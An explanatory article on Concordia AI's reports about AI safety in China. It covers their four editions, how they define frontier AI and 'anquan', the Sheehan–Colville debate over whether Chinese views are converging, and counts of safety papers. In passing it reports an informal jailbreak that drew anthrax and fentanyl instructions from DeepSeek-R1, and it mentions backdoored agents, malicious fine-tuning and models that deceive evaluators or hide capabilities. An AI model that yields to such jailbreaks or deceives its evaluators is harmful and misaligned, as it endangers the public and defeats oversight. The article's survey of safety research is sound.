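# Concordia AI's State of AI Safety in China Reports

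## What the reports are and who writes them

*The State of AI Safety in China* is a series of English-language reports on how Chinese researchers, officials, companies and experts deal with the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, has published four editions, in October 2023, May 2024, July 2025 and July 2026. It uses "AI safety" to mean preventing broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse. The reports focus on frontier AI, which roughly means the most capable general-purpose models, along with specialised models that have dangerous uses.

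The reports are landscape reviews, or surveys of a field. Their authors identify the people and institutions working in the field, list what these have published, decided or promised, and note where they find little or nothing. They do not run experiments or test a theory. Most of the work is finding documents, sorting them and, in this case, reading them in Chinese for people who cannot. The choice of documents and categories therefore matters as much as the authors' conclusions.

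### The gap in 2023

In the summary of the 2023 edition, Concordia AI wrote that China's actions on AI affected the whole world, but that foreigners understood little of Chinese thinking on AI safety. It wrote the report to improve that understanding. It knew of no earlier report that tried to map the whole field, and it hoped other institutions would add to the work.

Language was part of the difficulty, because Chinese regulations, standards, speeches and newspaper essays seldom come with an official English version, and even a committee's name can have several translations. The 2024 edition therefore prints Chinese names in characters beside the English and ends with four slides of acronyms that give each body's name in both languages. Readers who know Chinese can use these names to find the original documents, while other readers depend on Concordia AI's translation.

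The first edition came out on 23 October 2023, just before the UK AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers on frontier AI that a Chinese vice-minister attended. Jason Zhou, Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse (2024) write in *The State of AI Safety in China* that Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, shared the first edition with other people at the summit. The organisation then briefed more than a dozen institutions on it, including the Brookings Institution, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Google DeepMind and the Tony Blair Institute. Politico and Sixth Tone covered it, and Jeffrey Ding recommended it in ChinAI, his newsletter on Chinese AI. This is the publisher's own account of its success, but the names show that the reports reach mostly Western policy institutes and AI companies.

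### Concordia AI

Concordia AI (安远AI) was formerly called Concordia Consulting. It is a certified social enterprise, meaning that it trades as a company does but exists for a social purpose. It describes itself as independent of every government and political group, though it advises Chinese bodies and has taken consulting fees from companies.

Zhou, Ng and Tse divide its work into three lines:

- It advises on AI safety and governance in China, through policy advice, lectures and forums.
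- It tries to build up technical safety research in China. It organised what it calls the country's first fellowship on AI safety and alignment (alignment is the effort to make an AI system's behaviour match human intentions or values). In June 2023 it also co-hosted a full-day forum on the same subjects at the yearly conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that trains its own models.
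- It promotes international cooperation. The reports serve this aim most directly, along with a newsletter and a website of translated articles by Chinese experts.

Zhou, Ng and Tse also call Concordia AI the only social enterprise in China that focuses on AI safety and governance. The claim is hard to check from outside, but it fits what other observers describe. Nathan Labenz, host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, spent two weeks in China in July 2026. According to the show notes for the podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026), he found no counterpart there to American AI safety nonprofits; universities do the analogous work. ChinaTalk, in *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, attributes the difference largely to money and charity law. The Charity Law of 2016 places charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. Another law of the same year requires foreign nonprofits to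 register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner. China does have some independent safety organisations, but ChinaTalk finds them generally short of staff or opaque about their finances. Few accounts of the Chinese field from inside the country are available in English.

Since 2023, the organisation has expanded its work well beyond the reports. In 2025 it hosted a safety forum at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a large state-backed gathering held each July in Shanghai. That same week, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), it ran a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and institutes at Oxford and Tsinghua universities. It also worked with Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research laboratory, to write a framework for managing severe AI risks. Ng is listed as a contributor to the *International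 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a multinational review of the science.

In 2023 Concordia AI mostly described other people's work, but by 2026 it was also contributing to the field by testing models. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform plots capability scores against safety scores for 47 Chinese and foreign models. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July 2026.

### The four editions

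The 2023 edition is about 160 pages of continuous prose. It covers domestic governance, international governance, technical safety research, expert views on AI risk, self-governance by AI labs, and public opinion. Because it was the first edition, it also goes back to warnings by Chinese experts from 2016 and company ethics principles from 2018.

Concordia AI issued an update seven months later, encouraged by the first edition's reception and the speed of events. The 2024 edition, dated 14 May, is a deck of 107 slides by Zhou, Ng and Tse. A typical slide has a claim as its heading and a few bullet points of evidence below. This format makes the document quick to consult but leaves little room to explain why one piece of evidence outweighs another. The deck has somewhat less content than the slide count suggests, because the table of contents reappears before each new section.

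The 2024 report covers the same six subjects as the 2023 report, in a different order. Technical research now comes first and fills 27 slides, while public opinion fills two. An introduction on scope precedes the six subjects, and two sections, on resources and the publisher, follow them. Concordia AI moved much of the underlying material from the slides to two databases that it keeps updating, one of Chinese documents on AI governance and one of technical safety papers and research groups. Readers who want to know how a figure in the slides was produced have to read the database's guide.

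Concordia AI released the 2025 edition at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), which ran from 26 to 28 July that year. The report covers developments from May 2024 to June 2025. A sister report on AI safety in Singapore came out at the same event.

Gabriel Wagner and Erik Lindblad announced the 2026 edition on 14 July, three days before WAIC opened. The Cognitive Revolution lists them as authors together with Ng and Tse, and gives the period covered as July 2025 to June 2026. An interactive companion website, launched at the same time, lets visitors explore the database of papers and research groups.

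| Edition | Date | Period covered | Form and authors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 23 October 2023 | Up to October 2023 | Prose report of about 160 pages |
| 2024 | 14 May 2024 | Mainly October 2023 to May 2024 | 107 slides by Zhou, Ng and Tse, with two databases |
| 2025 | July 2025, at WAIC | May 2024 to June 2025 | Report, with a sister report on Singapore |
| 2026 | 14 July 2026 (announcement) | July 2025 to June 2026 | Report by Wagner, Lindblad, Ng and Tse, with a companion website |

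The editions cover almost continuous periods, so a reader can follow one subject from 2023 to the middle of 2026. But numbers from different editions are comparable only where their definitions match, and Concordia AI has changed some of its definitions. The 2024 edition also covers only about seven months, while the 2025 edition covers fourteen, which would by itself give the later edition more to list.

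### The newsletter and the review of 2024

Concordia AI also publishes a newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, whose title is easy to confuse with that of the reports. In May 2024 it was fortnightly and had just over 700 subscribers. Issue 19 covered January to March 2025 because work on the AI summit in France and other projects had delayed it. Concordia AI said in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) that it would return to monthly issues. By September 2026 the newsletter was close to fortnightly again, with issue 28 on the 10th and issue 29 on the 23rd.

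The newsletter covers events one at a time, soon after they happen. In the special issue on WAIC 2025, most entries have parts on background, content and implications. The implications are an early reading, and the writers often say so. They wrote, for example, that too few details were public to judge the impact of the Chinese proposal for a global AI cooperation organisation. An edition of the report is written later, when its writers can see which announcements led to something.

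The same website also carries longer analyses, accounts of Concordia AI's own activities and results from its model tests. Wagner and Lindblad write many of the newsletter's regular issues and also wrote the 2026 edition of the report, so when the two publications agree, they often reflect the same people's judgement.

Between the reports of May 2024 and July 2025, Concordia AI published *AI Safety in China: 2024 in Review* (2025) on its site. This overview of the calendar year comes close to being an edition in its own right. Its five parts cover domestic governance, international governance, technical research, expert views and corporate governance, and Concordia AI explicitly links them to the chapters of the first two editions. The review omits public opinion. Each part ends with expectations for 2025.

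Readers can mix up the dates because the review covers all of 2024, while the 2024 edition stops in May of that year. The edition draws on papers from April 2023 to May 2024, and the review draws on papers up to mid-December, so their figures "for 2024" can differ and both be right.

### Chinese institutions in the reports

A few Chinese bodies turn up in almost every part of the reports, usually as acronyms.

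- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the internet regulator. Ng, in *AI Policy in China*, a talk that she drew from the 2024 edition, names it as the main force behind the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI services.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) deals with research policy and often speaks for China on AI abroad. The vice-minister at Bletchley Park, Wu Zhaohui, came from there.
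- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) is the industry ministry.
- TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It writes technical standards, most of them voluntary, including those on AI safety and security.
- The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a large think tank under MIIT. Concordia AI believes that it may publish more on AI governance than any comparable Chinese institute.
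- The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) is an industry association under the supervision of four central government departments. It works closely with CAICT.
- Shanghai AI Lab, or SHLAB, trains the InternLM family of models and has a research programme on safe and trustworthy AI.
- The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appears only from 2025 onwards. It presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries, but ChinaTalk describes it as a network of people who already have jobs at Tsinghua University, CAICT and similar places.

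These bodies share people and projects. Zhou Bowen runs Shanghai AI Lab and also chairs TC260's working group on AI safety standards. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists Wei Kai of CAICT as a vice-chair of the group. CAICT and AIIA built a safety benchmark (a standard set of test questions for models) together. When several of these institutions begin to write about the same risk within a few months, a reader who counts each document as a separate judgement will overestimate how many people have reached a conclusion.

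## What the reports count as AI safety

How much AI safety work someone finds in China depends on what they count as AI safety. Zhou, Ng and Tse define their scope on two slides near the start of the 2024 edition, one classifying AI models and the other kinds of harm. This scope excludes much of what Chinese officials would discuss under the Chinese word for "safety."

### Which models are in scope

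The 2024 edition follows the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit in focusing on frontier AI. Zhou, Ng and Tse define the term using a chart that sorts models into four groups by generality and potential harm. Narrow AI here means a system built for one kind of work.

| | Less potential harm | More potential harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow AI | Out: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | In: systems with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering |
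| General AI | Out: models below the frontier, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 | In: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Meta's Llama 2 and more advanced models |

The chart gives examples but no threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, that would separate GPT-3 from GPT-3.5. AlphaFold is an awkward case because biologists use it, as they do the bioengineering models that the authors count as dangerous. The distinction depends on a judgement about how much each tool could help someone do harm.

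### Safety, security and *anquan*

Kinds of harm are harder to sort, partly because of the language. Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security, so the Chinese term for "AI safety" (人工智能安全) also means "AI security". In English, Zhou, Ng and Tse distinguish AI safety, which means preventing broadly harmful consequences of AI, from AI security, which means preventing others from attacking or compromising AI systems.

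The report is about safety, so its authors exclude three subjects that they class as security:

- the cybersecurity of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model
- the security of a model's data
- the physical security of the facilities where developers build AI

The reports also exclude lethal autonomous weapons because they cover only non-military risks.

The reports include some subjects that touch on security. They cover the misuse of frontier AI for cyberattacks, or to develop biological or chemical weapons, because the AI system is the means of attack. They also cover the resistance of frontier models to adversarial attack, meaning inputs designed to make a model misbehave. Here the model is the target, which ought to make this a security problem. It is probably included because a user who tricks a model out of its safeguards can then use it against other people.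 A thief who copies the weights can do that too, yet the reports exclude the protection of weights. A Chinese company would therefore get no credit under these definitions for guarding its best model well against theft.

When it is unclear whether a Chinese text means safety or security, Zhou, Ng and Tse write "AI safety/security". Sheehan (2024) does the same in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The slash is accurate, but readers still have to work out which meaning applies.

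Concordia AI does not always write "safety/security" in its newsletter. In *ChinAI #343*, Ding translates the title of a 2025 report by the think tank CAICT as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes what appears to be the same document as a "comprehensive AI safety report".

The translation of one Party leadership slogan can affect how English readers understand it. Sheehan translates it as a call to ensure that AI is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". Leaders had used it for years, he writes, in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI rather than to the technical safety of the systems. The slogan came up again in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership group, held a study session on AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* translates it as "safe, reliable, and controllable"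 and treats the session as a strong signal that the leadership is paying closer attention to AI development and safety. An English reader who sees only "safe" and "controllable" may well think of a machine that escapes its operators. Concordia AI also noted that the official summary of the session was generic and mentioned neither generative AI nor artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

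### Where content security fits

Content security means controlling what a model may output, including blocking politically forbidden material. Chinese regulators have worked on it longer than on any frontier risk. Sheehan describes China's first two AI regulations, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, as rules about AI's role in creating and spreading content online. Yet the 2024 edition's slide on what it excludes does not mention content security.

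Content security fits neither of the two definitions well. A chatbot can praise a banned movement without anyone having attacked it, so this is not AI security. Whether the answer is a broadly harmful consequence depends on who is judging, and a Chinese censor would say that it is. In practice, the report leaves out content security more because of the word "frontier" than the word "safety", since a weak chatbot can produce forbidden text as easily as a strong one.

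The 2024 edition of *State of AI Safety in China* reports that several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, but that these bodies worked mainly on content and data security rather than frontier AI safety. It also reports that researchers were looking beyond toxicity, bias and content security and paying more attention to power-seeking by models and to chemical or biological misuse. Under the report's definition of AI safety, the industry committees are evidence of a gap, though they would be evidence of a busy field if it counted everything that Chinese speakers call *anquan*.

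The reports separate AI safety from content control less clearly when they classify individual research papers. They include FLAMES, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Lab that tests models for both standard harmlessness principles and Chinese values such as harmony. The 2024 edition also counts watermarking and deepfake detection as safety research, although Chinese regulators first treated deepfakes as an online content issue.

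### One sentence read in two ways

In July 2024 the Chinese Communist Party released a major policy document that called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the English version Sheehan quotes. The Chinese word translated as "safety" is *anquan*.

If *anquan* here means content security, oversight would fall on companies that offer AI services to the public. A regulator would require them to filter their training data and check the model's answers to test questions against a list of forbidden subjects. A small model would need as much checking as a large one, while a model available only inside the laboratory would need little or none. China already had rules of this kind in 2024, so the sentence would be a call for more of them.

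If AI safety means frontier risk, oversight would fall on the developers of the most capable models and would have to start before release. The regulator would want to know whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, break into a computer network or resist being shut down. Models that a company used only internally would matter too, because people could lose control of them. Most of this would be new, and the regulator would need different tests and probably different experts.

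The sentence could also refer to protecting AI systems against hackers. The wording alone does not show which of the three meanings is intended, so readers have to see what officials do next. For example, the regulations on algorithms and deepfakes required "safety/security evaluations", but Sheehan explains that the purpose was to stop content that was politically sensitive or that infringed other rights of Chinese citizens, rather than to find dangerous behaviour, as the term might suggest.

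Some documents are much easier to interpret. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry issued ethical norms that called for AI to remain under human control at all times. This is close to what AI safety researchers elsewhere ask for, however one understands *anquan*. But the norms were soft law from a single ministry, as Sheehan points out, and did not necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership.

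### The argument over convergence

In August 2024, Sheehan used these documents to argue that Chinese views on extreme risks from AI were changing. He wrote that for most of the previous five years nobody could tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the worry about these risks, but that there was now mounting evidence that they did. He wrote that the concern began among elite scientists around 2020 and then appeared to gain some hold in top policy circles.

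His evidence about scientists is strong. In 2021, Gao Wen, the director of a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on an AGI that improves itself until it far surpasses people. Gao and his co-authors expected the result to be catastrophic unless people took sufficient countermeasures, so the paper was clearly about the dangers of advanced AI, not censorship. Gao also sat on several high-level advisory bodies and had lectured the Politburo on AI, so he could convey his views to the leadership.

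The evidence about officials is more limited, resting on the 2021 norms and the ambiguous sentence from July 2024. Sheehan calls the 2024 document potentially significant but says that major questions remain about what China intends. His article supports the claim that leading scientists were worried and that some officials might be listening, but it does not establish that *anquan* had acquired a new meaning in Chinese law.

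Alex Colville of China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, answered this argument in the summer of 2025, just after China announced a Global AI Governance Action Plan. He thought Western researchers were too ready to believe that China's idea of safety was approaching their own, and he named Sheehan, Sheehan's Carnegie colleague Scott Singer, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic.

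Colville's main example is a pledge on AI *anquan* that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Singer had taken it as a sign of surprising agreement between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophic risk. Colville compares the pledge with a set of standards that the CAC, the internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. The accompanying sample questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to the standards. Colville concludes that the companies probably meant the same thing by *anquan* in both documents, with political security first.

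He is right about the standards. Concordia AI judged in *AI Safety in China #21* that China's first national standards on AI security, apparently the same ones, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks.

His inference from the standards to the pledge is weaker, because a company can help write a censorship rule and still mean something else when it promises safety elsewhere. According to Audible's *China's AI Safety Evolution*, a description of a podcast about the 2025 edition, the signatories also pledged to invest in frontier safety research, which is hard to read as censorship. Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds that the new version puts marginally more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, although DeepSeek did not take part.

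Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur cultural preservation. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock statements about the government's work for ethnic cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some, along with praise for government initiatives. These answers are consistent with content rules shaping the models, but Sheehan had never denied that such rules exist, and the answers cannot show whether the same companies also worry about biological weapons.

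In a later China Media Project article, *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers describe using a simple jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards, to get DeepSeek-R1 to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and fentanyl. The tests were informal, but they suggest that a company can satisfy the censors and still leave a frontier risk unaddressed.

Sheehan and Colville disagree more about which texts deserve most weight than about the facts. Colville looks at binding rules, which require companies to file a model with the CAC before they can legally launch it. The model passes only if it meets the CAC's standards. Sheehan looks at how research, speeches and policy documents are changing, though these are often not binding.

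Evidence since then supports parts of both arguments. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, examined version 2.0 of a national AI Safety Governance Framework. They found that its focus on information content had not weakened, while concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models had grown. The latest version also covers models that deceive their evaluators or conceal what they can do, risks unrelated to forbidden speech. But it imposes no mandatory duties based on a model's capabilities, according to an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*.

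Chinese officials have broadened what they discuss under *anquan*, but the older concern with political security remains central. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, set out six main risks from AI. Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Newsweek, reports that he put the security of the regime first.

Even the meaning of "loss of control" is disputed. Xi Jinping used the phrase in his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, and sceptics take it to mean loss of social control. Nathan Labenz, on The Cognitive Revolution, calls this reading incomplete but not wrong, since Xi also spoke of keeping AI under human control and of living with machines that think.

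Colville also argues that an authoritarian state's use of AI to manipulate information and shape public opinion is itself a catastrophic risk, and he cites the AI safety strategist Benjamin Hilton in support. Better translation would not answer this objection. The only misuse Zhou, Ng and Tse mention on their scope slide is cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. If Colville is right, they left out a danger that belongs in the report when they set content control aside.

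### The scope after 2024

The 2025 edition seems to have replaced the 2024 edition's term "frontier AI risks" with "general-purpose AI risks", judging by Audible's description. The harms are still misuse, accidents and loss of control. On a strict reading, the new term covers the lower row of the chart, so it would include weaker general models such as GPT-3 and exclude narrow models for bioengineering.

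The change may be smaller than that, because the old term remains in use at least for the research data. The same description still uses "frontier AI safety research" for technical papers, and The Cognitive Revolution uses the same label for the database that accompanies the 2026 edition. The new wording could affect comparisons of policies and company practices more, because a rule for every public chatbot fits "general-purpose AI" much better than "frontier AI".

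Even an unchanged definition would cover a different set of models over time, because the models have changed. GPT-3.5 was near the frontier in 2022. If Concordia AI kept it as the lower limit, the scope would include more models every year, including small ones that nobody now calls frontier. If the limit rose with the technology, a later edition would exclude models that an earlier one had included.

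Concordia AI's own list of frontier risks has also grown. When it launched its risk monitoring platform in 2025, the list covered cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*. By July 2026 the platform also covered manipulation. Manipulation brings the list a little closer to content security, since both concern how a model's words affect people.

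AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make it harder to separate safety from security. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a Chinese standards report that deals mainly with data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems. The standards report also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which Concordia AI takes as a sign of some concern about loss of human control. The 2024 definitions would cover the limits on autonomy but not the data leaks. Unauthorised tool use could fall inside or outside them, depending on whether the agent did it unprompted or an attacker caused it.

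## Counts of technical research papers

Concordia AI's definition of frontier AI strongly affects its count of technical research papers. The monthly number of papers in its database has grown several-fold since 2023, and some observers take such growth as evidence of concern. Sheehan, for example, cites a growing number of papers in arguing that Chinese views were changing.

Papers have one advantage over speeches as evidence, because producing a paper requires research. But the count depends heavily on which papers Concordia AI includes.

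### How a paper gets into the database

For the 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI collected papers released between April 2023 and May 2024. Each paper had to be relevant to safety, include a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, and study a frontier model, which in practice meant a large model or one for scientific research. Preprints qualified, so new work could be added quickly, but some of it may not have been peer reviewed.

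The condition about frontier models excludes many papers. Suppose two teams discover the same way to fool an AI system with a doctored picture. One team tests it on a small image classifier and the other on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that handles both text and images. The database would include only the GPT-4V paper.

Zhou, Ng and Tse acknowledge that they lose many safety papers this way, but they wanted a clearly defined set that they could be confident about. This is sensible for a reading list, but it makes the trend harder to interpret. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers around the world switched from smaller models to large ones. A laboratory that had studied doctored pictures for years would have entered the database only when it first tried them on a large model, so it would have looked new to safety research. Some of the growth since 2023 must come from such switches,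 and a parallel count of papers on small models would show how much.

### The six classes of research

Zhou, Ng and Tse sort the papers into six classes, which they adapted from the work of Dan Hendrycks, an American AI safety researcher.

- Alignment covers work on controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions good for society. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, for example, has written on weak-to-strong correction, in which a small model learns to correct a larger one's answers.
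- Robustness means resilience to outside interference. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the company RealAI tested how well GPT-4V and Google's Bard withstood images designed to mislead them.
- Systemic safety deals with broader risks that involve AI, including cyberattacks, scientific misuse and deepfakes. Microsoft Research Asia and the University of Science and Technology of China studied how people might misuse AI in chemistry, and built a set of test questions on it.
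- Monitoring through evaluations means testing models for hazardous abilities that emerge unplanned. OpenEval, a test suite from Tianjin University, includes questions on power-seeking and self-awareness.
- Monitoring through interpretability means explaining what goes on inside a model. A Peking University laboratory used a simple linear method to read beliefs from a language model's internal activity.
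- Other monitoring includes work on trojans, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and on calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The slides on notable papers give no example of this class.

The boundaries between these classes are loose. Researchers at Peking University and WeChat AI planted backdoors in AI agents that shop online or use software tools. Their paper appears under robustness, although a backdoor is much the same as a trojan. Shanghai AI Lab's FLAMES benchmark appears under evaluations, although it tests a model's values rather than any dangerous ability. Work on agents could fall into almost any class, so Concordia AI had to search titles for the word "agent" to see how common it was in 2024, and found 17 papers.

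Alignment was the largest class in the 2024 edition, while research on the interpretability of frontier models was scarce. Zhou, Ng and Tse attribute part of that scarcity to their selection rule, which excludes the many interpretability studies that use small models because they are easier to analyze. The finding therefore does not show that Chinese laboratories neglected interpretability in general.

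Alignment research had broadened since 2023. Earlier work had mostly tried to improve reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. By spring 2024, several groups were studying unlearning, which makes a trained model forget particular material, and others were asking how to align several agents that work together. Researchers at a Tsinghua institute argued that developers must fit an agent to its user's intentions, its surroundings and its own limits of time and money, all at once.

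In its review of 2024, Concordia AI followed these subjects through the rest of the year. Some researchers used unlearning to defend models against jailbreaks. Two studies were on ways to prevent malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a model further to remove its safeguards. Preventing this matters particularly in China, where leading companies release their models' weights for anyone to download and retrain. The number of interpretability papers also grew, as did their share of the total. Researchers looked for the individual neurons, layers and attention heads (components that link one part of a text to another) that a model's safe behaviour depends on.

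### The number of papers a month

Zhou, Ng and Tse found an average of 6 papers a month over the first seven months they studied and nearly 15 a month over the next six, or about 130 in all. Later figures come from Concordia AI's review of 2024 and from Nathan Labenz, who gave a number for 2026 on his podcast.

| Period | Papers a month | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
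| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| April to December 2023 | About 7 | Concordia AI |
| January to mid-December 2024 | 18 | Concordia AI |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

The first four figures cover overlapping periods, so they can be checked against one another. Seven papers a month from April to December 2023 makes about 63. About 42 of those had appeared by the end of October, which leaves about 21 for November and December. If the six months from November produced nearly 90 papers, then almost 70 appeared between January and April 2024, or about 17 a month. This is very close to the average of 18 for the whole year, so the two sets of figures are consistent. They suggest that output jumped around the end of 2023 and then stayed roughly level.

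Concordia AI also noticed the steady rate and suggested that interest might have levelled off after rising sharply in the two years following ChatGPT's release. It thought growth could pick up again if agents, robots or AI for science drew more attention. If the 2026 figure is comparable, growth did pick up, and output roughly tripled in two years.

The 2026 figure is less certain than the earlier ones. Labenz gave it in round numbers on The Cognitive Revolution, taking it from the companion website to the 2026 edition. He also said that Chinese researchers produced just a couple of papers a month in 2023, whereas Concordia AI's average for that year was about seven. He may have been thinking of the earliest months. Output grew seven- to ninefold from Concordia AI's 2023 average by mid-2026, somewhat less than the more than tenfold rise Labenz described.

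Comparing 2023 with 2026 also assumes that Concordia AI applied the same rule throughout, which it may not have done. In the 2024 edition, papers needed a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, while the review of 2024 refers to papers by Chinese institutions. A paper by a Chinese researcher at an American university might fit the first wording but not the second. Better search methods would also raise the count even if researchers wrote no more papers.

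It is also unclear what counts as "frontier". Labenz's sample of recent Chinese work includes two papers on vision-language-action models, which control robots. Such models are often much smaller than the leading chatbots, so it is debatable whether the papers would have counted under the 2024 rule. These uncertainties are unlikely to account for a sevenfold rise, but they make the exact multiple unreliable.

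For comparison, Labenz asked chatbots how many papers the United States or the English-speaking world produced. Their estimates ranged from about 50 a month to a few hundred, so China could be anywhere from level to several times behind. Labenz concluded that American output was a multiple of China's, but less than ten times as large. The estimates are too rough to support that conclusion, as the chatbots' answers included the caveat that the number depended on what he wanted to count.

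### Which research groups count as key

To find out who was behind the papers, Zhou, Ng and Tse looked at the last two or three names on each one, where computer scientists usually list the senior people who guided the project. They called these people anchor authors. A key research group is one with at least one researcher who was an anchor author on three or more papers in the database.

For example, if a hypothetical professor is listed last on three frontier safety papers from her laboratory, her group qualifies. A large institute that publishes six such papers, each with different senior researchers listed last, does not. The rule favours groups in which one senior person works on safety over a sustained period. This suits universities, where a professor heads a laboratory for many years and is named on most of its papers. Companies reorganise their teams more often, which may partly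 explain why universities dominate the list.

The 2023 edition had listed 13 groups under a much looser standard, and the 2024 edition listed 11. Zhou, Ng and Tse removed five groups that had published too little relevant work since 2023. They merged two Tsinghua groups because Huang Minlie had led the relevant work at both. This left seven, and they added four:

- ByteDance's Responsible AI team
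- the Computer Vision and Digital Art Lab at Peking University
- the AI Security Lab at Shanghai Jiao Tong University
- the Natural Language Processing Lab at Tsinghua University

Zhou, Ng and Tse write that their data showed more Chinese groups taking an interest in safety, but that fewer passed the stricter test, so the list was shorter.

By December 2024 the number of key groups, again defined as those with at least three papers, had risen from 11 to 24. Concordia AI noted that the monthly number of papers had held steady over that period, and suggested that more researchers were making frontier safety their main focus.

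The number of groups may have grown simply because the database covered a longer period, about 13 months in May 2024 and more than 20 by December. In the 2024 edition, Zhou, Ng and Tse describe the test for inclusion as three papers "over the past year". A professor who guides two safety papers a year would have two after 13 months, so her group would not qualify. After 20 months she may well have three, and her group would qualify even though her habits had not changed. The total number of papers also roughly doubled over the same period, as did the number of groups. Concordia AI's interpretation is stronger if it dropped older papers when it updated the list, because otherwise the list would have grown even if no one had become more committed.

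Some laboratories are also hard to classify by nationality. Concordia AI counted two private company laboratories among the key groups in May 2024 and five at the end of the year. The two from May appear to be ByteDance's Responsible AI team and Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft Research Asia is in China, but an American company owns it. ByteDance is a Chinese company, but Zhou, Ng and Tse left its team off their map of Chinese groups because researchers in the United States had done the safety work.

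Two of the 11 groups listed in May 2024 were private company laboratories, one at Microsoft and one at ByteDance. There are good reasons to include both, since Microsoft's researchers belong to the Chinese research community and ByteDance could apply its team's findings to its products in China. But neither laboratory was both Chinese-owned and working on safety in China, a striking gap given how many large models Chinese companies were building at the time.

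### Awards and citations as signs of quality

A count gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. Zhou, Ng and Tse try to correct for this by looking at the anchor authors' earlier achievements. They check whether each researcher has reported winning, or being nominated for, a best-paper award at any of nine leading machine learning conferences. They also check whether the researcher appears in a Stanford University team's list of highly cited scientists, which covers roughly the top 2% in each field.

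Six of the 11 key groups had an anchor author with an award or nomination, and seven had one on the Stanford list. Eight had at least one of these honours, so five had both. Zhou, Ng and Tse conclude that these groups' future safety research is likely to be good. They call the measures standard in the field but "incomplete and lagging", and encourage readers to judge the papers for themselves.

The Stanford list's citation data stopped at the end of 2022, before any paper in the database came out, so the list reflects older work that may have had nothing to do with safety. The rule for choosing groups also favours established professors who put their names on many papers, and such people tend to have many citations, so it is not very surprising that eight of 11 groups pass. Finding out whether safety attracts unusually strong researchers would require the same figure for Chinese machine learning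 groups that work on other subjects.

Two of the three groups without an honour, the Peking University vision laboratory and the AI Security Lab in Shanghai, were newcomers to the list. Both still contributed to papers that Zhou, Ng and Tse single out as notable. The vision laboratory worked on reading beliefs inside a language model, and a professor from the Shanghai group helped write an international study of the risks of using AI agents in science.

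Judgements of particular papers would be better evidence. The 2024 edition has one, from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, which listed a ByteDance paper on unlearning among the best machine learning safety papers of 2023. This is an outside opinion of the safety work itself, but it covers only one paper, from the team whose researchers were in the United States.

### A broader count for comparison

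The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, has counted safety research very differently. It trained a machine learning model to find safety articles in a collection of hundreds of millions of academic works. ETO defines safety research very broadly, including work on security and related concerns, and does not require articles to study a frontier model. It describes its results as estimates because the classifier makes mistakes. The count also excludes articles that appeared only in Chinese.

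ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics for 2019 to 2024, lets readers compare China with the United States. An article counts for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there, so a joint article by researchers in China and the United States counts for both.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Growth, 2019 to 2024 | 66% | 365% |
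| Share of all safety articles | 21% | 12% |
| Share of the most-cited safety articles | 30% | 16% |
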